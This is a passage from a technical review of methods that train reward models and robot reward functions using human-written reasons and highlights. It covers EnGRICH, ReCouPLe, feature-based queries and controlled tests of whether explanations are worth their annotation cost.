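If two points are right, one is omitted and one is wrong, $q$ is 4/7, or 0.57, so a right verdict scores about 1.29 in total. Correcting the wrong point would raise $q$ to 0.86, while deleting it would raise $q$ to 0.67.

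Li and colleagues compared several methods on the same 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across seven benchmarks.

| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding right verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
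| Reward from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating human critiques worked worse than rewarding correct verdicts, as the results from HelpSteer2-Preference suggested it would, and it left Qwen3-4B less accurate than before training. The earlier methods for grading critiques performed about as well as rewarding verdicts alone, although the researchers who developed them had reported gains. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used only a fifth of the comparisons, however, so human reasons may still reduce the amount of data needed. A run that rewarded only correct verdicts on the same 12,000 comparisons would show whether they do.

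### What people's reasons still add

EnGRICH's advantage of about 3 points over rewarding verdicts alone depended on adapting the human critiques and extending them to comparisons without human reasons. When Li and colleagues stopped training the list writer after it had learned from the human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7 percent, below the 67.4 percent for verdicts alone. When they graded critiques only on the 12,000 comparisons that had human reasons, the average was also 67.4 percent.

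RM-NLHF had found something similar. Giving the bonus only on comparisons with human critiques was worse than giving no bonus, which the paper attributes to conflicting rewards from the two kinds of data.

The most direct test of whether human reasons help varied the number of critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 comparisons and verdicts. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques. But each critique came with a list of key points written by Qwen3.7-Max, so some of the gain may have come from that model's judgment. A comparison with lists it wrote without seeing the human critiques would show how much the people contributed.

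There is some evidence that human reasons contain information a strong model lacks. In a small test, RM-NLHF asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether each of 49 critiques was sound. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels 73 percent of the time when it worked alone, and 92 percent when it compared the critique's main arguments with a person's. For the weaker GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49 to 86 percent. A current model might need less help. The labels may also have favored critiques that matched the human ones, because the researchers could see both.

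### Datasets of justified preferences

In all three projects, the human-written reasons used for training came from HelpSteer3, in which experts compared answers to general, coding, science and multilingual questions. This makes the results easier to compare, but the results could also reflect the habits of one group of annotators. As a check, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* had another group write short lists of reasons for creative-writing comparisons. It dropped the comparisons where annotators disagreed, which left 207 of 350. Language models ranked similarly on these and on HelpSteer3, with a correlation of 0.85.

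Other datasets cover questions on which people's values differ. One is Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues used its written reasons only to check their features, not to train a reward model. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment dataset also combines people's rankings of chatbot answers with their written reasons. OpenAI collected it to compare public views with its own rules for how its models should behave.

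These datasets would be a harder test for the grading methods, which judge each critique against one person's reasons. Suppose one annotator prefers an answer about immigration because it takes a clear position, and another rejects it for the same reason. A checklist based on the first annotator's reasons would penalize a critique that accurately explained the second annotator's preference. To learn from both, the reward model would need information about whose preference it was predicting.

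## Written reasons that limit what a reward may depend on

A reward model can learn to write a good critique and still base its score on something else. Some researchers, mostly in robotics, therefore use the stated reason to restrict what the score can depend on. If an annotator says that size decided the choice between two boxes, the difference between the model's scores for them has to come from size. In simulation, this has made reward models considerably more accurate when a spurious cue reverses. But the main experiment generated the reasons from the same reward function that produced the verdicts, and a false reason could reduce the model's accuracy as much as a true one improves it.

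### Asking which feature decided

The simplest way to collect a reason is to have people choose one from a list. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two simulated car journeys and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. The reward was a weighted sum of the seven features, which included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

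The method assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference. If feature $f$ has weight $\theta_f$ and adds up to $\Phi_f$ over a journey, the chance of naming it is

$$P(f)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A)-\Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A)-\Phi_i(B)|\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is higher for more reliable people. Suppose two journeys differ by 0.5 in distance to other cars and by 1.5 in speed, and $\beta$ is 1. Someone with a weight of 2 for distance and 1 for speed would name distance 38 percent of the time. Someone with a weight of 4 for distance would name it 62 percent of the time. The answer "distance" therefore makes the second set of weights 1.6 times as likely, relative to the first, as it was before.

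A careless answer does limited harm because it only shifts probabilities. In simulations where people named features at random, the system learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone.

Ten students then taught the system their own driving preferences, answering 20 questions of each kind. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with feature questions 74 percent of the time. The students compared the same number of journeys with each kind of question, but the experiment did not control for the time they spent, and the feature questions gave the system twice as many answers.

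People's comparisons also seemed more reliable when they were asked a feature question as well. By estimates from a small pilot study, people would choose the better of two journeys 0.5 points apart 94 percent of the time with feature questions and 69 percent of the time without them. Basu and colleagues suggest that the system may have made the comparisons easier by choosing journeys that differed in only a few features.

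Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the probability that the system gave to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Surprisingly, this probability fell to 0.23 when the system also predicted these answers and chose its questions accordingly.

### What silence implies

A question about the most important feature reveals little about the others. Peng and colleagues learn more from each answer by swapping the values of any features that people don't mention. In their main experiment, each mushroom had six features, such as color, smell and weight. If someone mentions only smell, the method can swap the other five in any combination, which turns one comparison into as many as 32.

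Peng and colleagues also ask which mushroom is better on each feature separately. The total loss is

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{mushrooms}}+\beta\,L_{\text{features}},$$

and they found that equal weights ($\beta=0.5$) worked best. Both additions helped the model learn from fewer comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered. In a test with descriptions that people had written of flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", GPT-4 converted each description into a list of features, and the method still learned faster than from comparisons alone.

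However, someone who asks for few stops may also care about price. They might not mention it because, for example, the two flights cost the same. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values that appear in the comparison. Swapping two equal prices changes nothing, whereas a method that concluded that price never matters would make a lasting mistake.

The feature might also matter only in combination with others. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preferences about bounciness, color or size. Some features, such as the toxicity of a chatbot answer, are also hard to swap.

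A person may also fail to notice a difference that matters to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the difference between two options by the attention it receives. In this model, people who give a difference 0.1 attention choose an answer that is 3 points better 57 percent of the time, the same rate as for an answer that is 0.3 points better when they give it full attention. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, so a feature that seems unimportant may just be hard to notice.

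Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, distinguish neglected features from irrelevant ones. When someone shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup, they may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. The robot looks for features that the person teaching it handled inconsistently across demonstrations, and a language model identifies which of these are irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones, and gives the irrelevant ones weights near zero.

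In simulation, this approach scored 13 percent higher than a standard method after 5 questions and 11 percent higher after 10. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned better when it told them which neglected feature to focus on, although the researchers gave it the correct list of neglected features. In simulations with only one neglected feature, this instruction eventually made the learned reward worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

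### Marking regions and moments

People can also point to what mattered in a picture or a movement without naming it. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, EXPAND, in which people judge a game-playing program's actions as good or bad and mark the relevant parts of the screen. EXPAND blurs everything else and trains the program to give its possible actions the same values on the blurred and original screens. An object detector outlines cars and lanes, so people mostly just deselect the irrelevant ones.

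In tests with simulated trainers, EXPAND needed about 35 percent less data in two of five games than learning from the same feedback without markings, and did no better in another. Blurring whole screens or cropping them at random did not help, which suggests that the markings mattered. A version that trained the program's attention to match the markings failed to learn any of the games.

People trained the program on a car-racing game for up to 30 minutes per run. They averaged 2,026 judgments with markings and 2,405 without, but the program still learned better from the marked ones. This is encouraging evidence from real people, but the researchers ran each method only three times.

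*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) proposes that people comparing two movements also mark the moments that decided their choice. The method measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes at each moment, then trains the reward model so that the marked moments have the largest effect. It is related to the penalties on input gradients used for images.

The gain was conclusive in only one of three simulated robot tasks, and the robots eventually did equally well with and without markings. No people took part. The verdicts came from the true reward, and the markings came from a program that analyzed an already trained robot. Karalus acknowledges that marking moments takes more mental effort than choosing, so the experiment can't show whether faster learning would save people any work.

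### Projecting the reward onto a reason

Hwang and colleagues, who devised the toy-box example, use written reasons and need no list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents movements, tasks and reasons as lists of numbers of the same length. A neural network converts a movement $\tau$ into an embedding $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays fixed during training converts the task description into $\theta$ and the reason into $\psi$. The reward is the inner product of the movement and the task:

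$$r(\tau)=\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta.$$

The method then splits the movement's embedding into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Taking the inner product of each part with $\theta$ splits the reward into $r_\parallel$, which the reason explains, and $r_\perp$, which it doesn't.

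Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the first for size and the second for color. The reason is "the box is larger", so $\psi=(1,0)$, and the task vector is $\theta=(1,1)$. Movement A picks up the large red box and has the embedding (2, 3). Movement B picks up the small blue box and has the embedding (1, 0). The table also shows what happens if the boxes swap colors.

| | A (large box) | B (small box) | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
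|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training colors** | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | | |
| Total reward | 5 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Part explained by size | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Remaining part | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| **Swapped colors** | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | | |
| Total reward | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Part explained by size | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Remaining part | 0 | 3 | −3 | |

When the colors swap, the total reward favors the wrong box, while the part explained by size still favors the right one.

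### The training losses

The first loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss computed from $r_\parallel$ alone, so it requires the reason to account for the choice. In the example it is $-\log 0.73=0.31$, and training can reduce it by widening the size gap.

This isn't enough by itself, because the robot uses the total reward after training, when nobody is giving reasons. A second loss therefore limits the remaining part. ReCouPLe has two versions of it. The equality version penalizes any difference in the remaining part:

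$$L_{\text{eq}}=\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2.$$

Here the penalty is $(3-0)^2=9$. The network can remove it by giving both movements the same second number, such as 1.5, whatever the color of the box. The gap in total reward is then 1 for either arrangement of colors, so the robot always favors the large box.

The inequality version requires only that the explained gap $d_\parallel$ be larger than the remaining gap $d_\perp$. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, its loss is

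$$L_{\text{ineq}}=-\log\sigma(d_\parallel-d_\perp)-\log\sigma(d_\parallel+d_\perp).$$

The first term can be read as the loss the model would have if the unexplained difference were reversed, and the second is the ordinary loss on the total reward. In the example, the reversal gives $\sigma(1-3)=0.12$, the chance of choosing A after the colors swap. If training widened the size gap to 5 and left the color gap at 3, this version's loss would be 0.13, but the equality penalty would still be 9.

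Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality version when a few reasons explain most choices, and the inequality version when movements differ in many ways that matter.

The last loss, the ratio regularizer, keeps the explained part from taking over the whole reward:

$$L_{\text{ratio}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel|+|r_\perp|+\epsilon}-\alpha\right).$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ is the largest share allowed. With $\alpha=0.7$, movement A gets no penalty because size accounts for only 2 of its 5 points. Movement B gets a penalty of about 0.3 because size accounts for its entire reward.

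The example assumes that the first number already measures size. In practice the network has to learn this, and training on the reason loss alone doesn't ensure that it will. If the larger box were always red, the network could encode redness in the direction of "the box is larger" and still predict every choice. Hwang and colleagues therefore train on several tasks together. The larger box is red in some tasks and blue in others, but the reason is always the same, so only size predicts the choice in all of them.

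### Results when the colors swap

The test of ReCouPLe used a simulated robot that had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the reason given was always that the cube was larger. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model preferred the correct movement after the colors were swapped. "Reason as an extra target" adapts the method of Peng and colleagues. It trains the model to predict choices from the reason's direction without restricting the rest of the reward.

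| Training | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 54.0 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 98.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Tasks together, no reasons | 60.0 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 100 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Reason as an extra target | 62.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 91.3 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0 | 94.0 | 77.3 | 100 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
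| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 100 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

The biggest improvement was in picking, from 54 to 82 percent. Training on a second task accounts for 6 of these 28 points, and the reasons account for the other 22. With four tasks, the advantage of the equality version nearly disappeared. It averaged 87.8 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for training on the same tasks without reasons, and it did worse than that training on pulling. The inequality version did no better than training without reasons in most of these tests.

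The gains were larger when the robot learned from camera images, where color is easier to detect. With four tasks, accuracy on picking rose from 53.3 percent without reasons to 96.0 percent with either version.

Removing the second loss lowered the four-task average to 74.5 percent, well below the average from training without reasons. Requiring the reason to explain the choice therefore hurt performance unless the model also had to ignore everything else.

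ReCouPLe also worked when most comparisons had no reason. With reasons for only a quarter of them, the equality version scored 78.3 percent on picking and 94.0 percent on placing, nearly the same as with reasons for all of them. Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. On picking, 200 comparisons per task with reasons gave 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent from 2,000 without reasons. The reduction may be smaller with real annotators, because every reason in this experiment was the same sentence, and a few hundred copies were enough to learn from.

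Since the network learns what each direction means, any sentence repeated across all the tasks might have worked, even an irrelevant one. Training with "the table is brown" would show whether the meaning mattered. Hwang and colleagues did try 16 paraphrases for each task, some of which mentioned color, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy on picking rose from 82.0 to 86.7 percent, so the method doesn't depend on exact wording.

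### A task without training comparisons

A second experiment used more varied reasons and tested whether they transferred to a new task. The robot learned to push a puck, push it around a wall, and lift it over a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers then tested the reward model on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. It scored 54.7 percent without reasons, 66.3 percent with the equality version, and 62.7 percent with the inequality version. Robots trained with the rewards learned from reasons succeeded up to twice as often as those trained with the reward learned without them.

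The new task had only 100 test comparisons, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points. Reasons also made the model less accurate on one of the training tasks, pushing around a wall. It scored 89.3 percent without reasons, 84.3 percent with the equality version and 82.3 percent with the inequality version.

### Reasons taken from the true reward

In both experiments a program wrote the reasons. For the cubes, size determined every verdict. For the pucks, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward favored the chosen movement, then picked one part at random as the reason, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. If three parts favored the movement by 2, 1 and 0 points, the program would name them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. These reasons were usually true but incomplete, which may be why they did not help on every task.

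Neither experiment includes anything like an annotator who sincerely gives the wrong reason. Suppose an annotator wants a box because it is large but says "because it's red". In the two-number example, the reason's direction becomes (0, 1), so color is the explained part and size is the remaining part. The table compares this with a partial reason, where the annotator also cared how close the box was but mentioned only size.

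| Loss | False reason: "it's red" | Partial reason: "it's larger" |
|---|---|---|
| Reason loss | Widens the color gap | Makes size explain choices that closeness decided |
| Equality version | Removes the size gap | Removes the effect of closeness |
| Inequality version | Requires color to outweigh size | Lets closeness count, but less than size |
| Ratio regularizer | Leaves room for other features, but not necessarily size | Leaves room for other features, but not necessarily closeness |

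The ratio regularizer offers little protection because the model can satisfy it by adding the same amount to both options, which does not change the choice.

You also can't tell from the losses that a reason is false. For the false reason "it's red", the reason loss is 0.05 and the equality penalty is 1, compared with 0.31 and 9 for the true reason. Both are lower for the false reason because the model already relied on color.

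Partial reasons do less damage if different annotators, or the same annotator at different times, mention different features, because one comparison might reduce the reward's dependence on closeness and another might restore it. But if everyone mentions the feature that is easiest to describe, the model will learn to ignore the others.

### Softer restrictions

The closest evidence on wrong reasons comes from an experiment that used demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025; led by a different Hwang) gave a robot arm instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" and used GPT-4o to select which of 19 measurements, such as the positions of the laptop and the person, were relevant. One version of the method deleted the other measurements. Another added random noise to them and penalized any resulting change in the reward.

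With a correct list, deletion and the penalty both did better than giving the model the instruction as an extra input. With GPT-4o's lists, which contained errors, deletion did poorly because the model had no access to measurements that were wrongly removed. The penalty still helped, since a model trained with it can use a wrongly listed measurement if the data strongly support doing so.

When instructions were clear, 79 percent of the measurements the model listed were relevant, compared with 53 percent for vague instructions such as "Stay close". The figure for vague instructions rose to 71 percent when GPT-5 first worked out their likely meaning by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path. Comparing the two options might similarly make an annotator's vague reason easier to interpret.

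ReCouPLe's restrictions are also penalties, so developers could weaken them when they trust the reasons less. The equality version would probably need weakening most. Basu and colleagues' approach goes further, because it treats each reason as uncertain evidence and can give less weight to people who name features unreliably. However, it can't correct an error that most people share. If most people credit color when size actually determined their choice, the method will overestimate color however much data it has.

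### Tests with human reasons

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or expensive, and they have not tested ReCouPLe with them. The other studies with people give only partial answers. Peng and colleagues gave their 36 participants the reward functions, so the participants could look up which features mattered. The people who trained the racing program marked parts of a screen in a game whose goal was clear.

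*PREDILECT* (2024) comes closer to using human-written reasons for preference comparisons. People watch two movements of a robot navigating among others, choose the one they prefer, and can explain their choice in their own words. A language model uses the explanation to highlight the relevant parts of each movement, and the reward model trains on both the choice and the highlights. Unlike ReCouPLe, it relies on a list of relevant features that the developers define in advance.

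The driving study is still the best of these tests for false reasons, because its participants had their own preferences and could have been wrong about them. But they chose from a list of seven features, and people report their priorities more accurately when they have a list. So the study doesn't show how well a reward model would do if it had to follow whatever reasons people wrote in their own words.

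## Testing whether explanations improved the model

People take longer to judge a pair when they have to write a reason, and the reason may be wrong. A developer needs to know whether the reasons improved the model enough to justify collecting them. Comparing a model trained with reasons to one trained without them isn't enough, because almost any extra training signal can change a model, as random image regions did in visual question answering. The comparison also doesn't show whether the annotators' extra time would have been better spent judging more pairs.

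### Four training runs

Suppose choosing between two answers takes one minute, and giving a reason triples the time. With 3,000 minutes, a developer can collect either 1,000 explained comparisons or 3,000 plain ones. The explained comparisons are worth collecting only if training on 1,000 of them produces a better model than training on 3,000 plain ones. The table gives invented results for four models, tested on ordinary comparisons and on comparisons where a spurious cue that usually accompanies the better answer accompanies the worse one.

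| Training data | Annotation time | Ordinary test | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons without reasons | 1,000 minutes | 70% | 45% |
| 1,000 comparisons with shuffled reasons | 3,000 minutes | 71% | 46% |
| 1,000 comparisons with their own reasons | 3,000 minutes | 74% | 62% |
| 3,000 comparisons without reasons | 3,000 minutes | 76% | 45% |

Adding reasons to the same 1,000 verdicts raises the model's score on the ordinary test by 4 points. Shuffled reasons raise it by only 1 point, so the other 3 depend on matching each reason to its own comparison. Adding 2,000 more comparisons without reasons raises the score by 6 points, so a developer who cares only about this test would do better to collect more comparisons. When the cue reverses, more comparisons with the same cue don't help, and the model trained with reasons scores 17 points higher than the one trained with more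 comparisons.

If the developer already knows about the cue, a stronger baseline would be to use the 3,000 minutes for comparisons in which the cue no longer predicts the preference, such as a large blue box against a small red one.

Shuffling can pair a reason with a verdict it contradicts, as when "the first answer is shorter" moves to a pair where the annotator chose the second answer. Such contradictions may harm the model trained on shuffled reasons, which makes the real reasons look better than they are. Rewriting each reason to refer to "the chosen answer" before shuffling avoids some of these contradictions. The run without reasons is still necessary, because the real reasons may beat the shuffled ones only because bad reasons are harmful.

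Small gaps can also arise by chance. If two models are tested on 1,000 comparisons and only one of them is right on 10 percent of those, the 95 percent margin of error for the gap in accuracy is about 2 percentage points. Developers should also repeat each run from several random starting points and try the same number of settings for each method.

### How much better explanations must be

If an explained example costs $c$ times as much as a plain one, explanations pay for themselves when

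$$A_{\text{explained}}(n)>A_{\text{plain}}(cn),$$

where $A(n)$ is the accuracy after training on $n$ examples. Suppose the error rate with plain examples falls as $an^{-b}$, a common pattern in machine learning. Collecting $c$ times as many plain examples then multiplies the error by $c^{-b}$. With $c=3$ and $b=0.2$, this factor is 0.80, so explanations must remove at least 20 percent of the errors to be worthwhile. With $b=0.5$, they must remove 42 percent.

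Explanations are therefore most likely to be useful where more data would barely help. When a cue is perfectly confounded with the real feature, $b$ is effectively zero on the reversed test, so any improvement from explanations is valuable.

The extra work that explanations require matters just as much. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed only 9 percent more time when they also highlighted passages, so 1,000 highlighted comparisons would have to improve the model more than 1,090 plain ones. Tests should also count the work of checking the explanations and converting them into a form the model can use.

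### Withholding explanations during the test

Explanations can inflate a model's accuracy if it receives them during the test as well. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, measured how much human-written explanations helped two small language models, T5 and BART. They trained each model with and without explanations, then calculated a score called TREU:

$$\text{TREU}=(A_{\text{with, with}}-A_{\text{without, without}})+(A_{\text{without, with}}-A_{\text{without, without}}).$$

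The first subscript is for training and the second for testing. The table shows T5's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in the test only | Explanations in training and test | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (everyday questions) | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 0.59 |
| CoS-E 1.11 (everyday questions) | 60.8 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 0.20 |
| CoS-E 1.0 (everyday questions) | 69.5 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 0.13 |
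| e-SNLI (inference) | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 | −0.16 |
| ComVE (sentences that defy common sense) | 88.0 | 52.7 | 94.9 | −0.28 |

BART gave the same ranking of the datasets. But the 98.9 percent on ECQA is probably inflated, since the explanations cover every answer option and so tend to reveal the right one. T5 models trained with explanations did worse than ordinary ones when tested without explanations. TREU measures how much useful information an explanation contains, which may include the answer itself. It does not measure what a model learns from the explanation.

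Yao and colleagues also trained T5 to write the explanation along with the answer, so that it could be tested without being given one. Accuracy fell from 57.2 to 51.3 percent on ECQA and from 69.5 to 64.6 percent on CoS-E 1.0. Training on written reasons also lowered accuracy in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Highlights can leak the answer too. Carton and colleagues found that BERT reached almost 100 percent accuracy on e-SNLI when trained and tested on highlighted words. They attribute this to leakage, because the annotators' highlighting instructions differed by label.

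*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by withholding explanations during the test. A teacher, either a person or a model, labels some examples and explains the labels. A student model trains on the labels and explanations, and is then tested on predicting the teacher's labels for new examples. The explanations' value is how much more accurate this student is than one trained on labels alone.

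To check that this measure is hard to fool, they had a BERT teacher label movie reviews and created highlights that gave away the label but explained nothing. These marked the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the second tenth in negative ones. With 1,000 reviews, the student's accuracy was 91.5 percent without highlights, 82.8 percent with these highlights, 90.6 percent with random ones, and 93.9 percent with highlights of the words to which the teacher paid most attention.

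For an older type of network trained on 4,000 reviews, the same attention highlights raised accuracy from 71.1 to 78.1 percent. Random highlights raised it to 75.8 percent, though that gain was not statistically significant. Without the random highlights for comparison, all 7 points would have seemed to come from good explanations.

A similar test can evaluate explanations of a language model's behavior. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could predict changes in a model's behavior after an edit to its prompt. Agents that could use tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

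Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which machine-written rationales people preferred. A rationale can have all three qualities and still teach a model nothing new. Conversely, T5 could use the CoS-E explanations, which earlier researchers had dismissed as noisy.

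### Two comparisons at equal cost

Pruthi and colleagues also used people as teachers. They reported results for several amounts of data, which allows a rough comparison at equal annotation effort. For the movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues collected, the best method trained BERT's attention to match people's highlights. For questions about Wikipedia passages, annotators linked each phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that meant the same thing, such as "mabel" and "Mabel Pines". The best method trained the model's attention to follow these links.

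| Movie reviews, accuracy (%) | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Labels and highlights | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

| Questions, F1 score | 500 questions | 1,500 questions | 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Answers and links | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

With the same labels, explanations improve the scores in every column. But highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time, so 600 highlighted reviews took about as long to annotate as 1,200 plain ones. The scores were nearly equal, at 81.5 percent with the highlighted reviews and 81.1 percent with the plain ones.

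If linking phrases tripled the time per question, 500 explained questions would yield a lower score than the 1,500 plain ones that could be collected in the same time (37.3 versus 43.7). Interpolating between the plain scores suggests that roughly 1,000 plain questions would match 500 explained ones, so the links would be worth collecting only if they less than doubled the time per question.

### Information the model lacks

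Explanations helped most clearly in a task that Hase and Bansal designed so that the input alone would reveal very little. Each example is a sequence of 20 numbers. The first number is a code for two pairs of numbers, and the second selects which pair to count. For example, a sequence that begins with 962 and 1 has the label 1 if it contains more 80s than 40s. If it began with 962 and 2, the label would depend on the 17s and 27s.

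The explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) lists the code and both pairs. The system retrieves explanations of training sequences, ideally ones with the same code, and adds them to the model's input. The model never receives the explanation for the sequence it is labeling.

The model was about 62 percent accurate when trained on 5,000 sequences with 500 codes and no explanations. Training on ten times as many sequences raised accuracy to 87 percent, but adding explanations to the original 5,000 raised it above 98 percent. In this task, explanations would have been worthwhile even if they had made each example ten times as expensive.

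The advantage depended on the rules being hard to infer. When the data contained only a few codes, with many examples of each, the model inferred the rules from the data, and telling it the rules didn't help.

Explanations gave no such benefit on existing datasets. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, on e-SNLI and on two datasets about relationships between people, places or things.

| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With retrieved explanations |
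|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. Doubling the plain TACRED data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples did produce a significant gain of 1.3 points. However, labeling 5,000 more examples takes much more work than writing the 169 explanations used for TACRED.

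The e-SNLI explanations suggest why retrieval added so little. One annotator explained that a passage about a baby doesn't imply that the baby is blonde because "Not all babies are blonde." A language model has probably learned this already, and the fact is relevant to few other examples. Hase and Bansal don't determine which problem was responsible. Retrieval can also fail when nothing connects a new example with the right explanation. In the number task, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 percent when Hase and Bansal removed the code from the sequences.

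### Knowing how to use an explanation

A model may receive the right information and still fail to use it. In another version of the number task, Hase and Bansal's explanations gave just the two numbers that determined the label instead of listing four, but accuracy was only about 75 percent.

A model can reach that score without knowing which pair matters. In half the cases, both pairs point to the same label, so either one gives the right answer. In the other half, the model is correct about 50 percent of the time, which gives 75 percent overall. Hase and Bansal's explanation is that the two extra numbers looked like the rest of the sequence, and nothing indicated that the model should count them.

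Yao and colleagues show that a model can learn to use explanations. An ordinary T5 model's accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 90.7 to 67.6 percent when the test included explanations. Training with explanations raised it to 98.1 percent, though leakage probably contributed. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confused the ordinary model, since annotators often explain why something does not follow. They suggest asking annotators to state relationships precisely instead of giving counterexamples.

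The results of early experiments with prompts depended heavily on the model. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave four language models solved examples, with or without explanations, and then asked a new question. In one task, the model read statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then had to say who hangs out with a student. The table shows accuracy in percent.

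| Model | No explanations | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |

The same kind of explanation lowered OPT's score by 11 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 15. The effect also depended on whether the model explained before or after answering. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 56.8 to 41.8 percent when it explained first, but rose to 59.4 percent when it answered first. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly a warning against assuming that every model can use an explanation that makes sense to a person. The cost of annotation hardly matters for prompts, because each prompt contained at most 32 explained examples.

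People don't always benefit from explanations either. For *CLUES* (2022), people acting as teachers wrote explanations of how to classify examples, and other people tried to use them. The best teachers often classified the examples almost perfectly, but in many tasks their students did much worse.

### Whether the explanation is true and complete

False explanations generally help less than true ones. Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed some of people's highlighting from the movie reviews. The more they removed, the less accurate the student became, with a correlation of −0.72. This test usefully supplements the shuffled control, because a benefit that comes from the content of explanations should shrink steadily as the content gets worse. In *CLUES*, explanations from the worst teachers left students no better than chance on most tasks.

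Truth isn't always necessary for a gain in accuracy, though, as the random regions in visual question answering showed.

An honest explanation can also mislead a model by leaving something out. One of Carton and colleagues' examples is the claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not highlight the fact that Legendary belongs to Wanda Group, and the claim is harder to reject without that fact.

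In Carton and colleagues' reading comprehension test, BERT got 26 percent of the questions wrong when given only people's highlights. It had answered 27 percent of those correctly from the full text, so using only the highlights changed about 7 percent of all answers from right to wrong, while changing about 13 percent from wrong to right. Some of the new errors may have occurred because the shortened passages were unlike BERT's training data, not because the highlights were bad.

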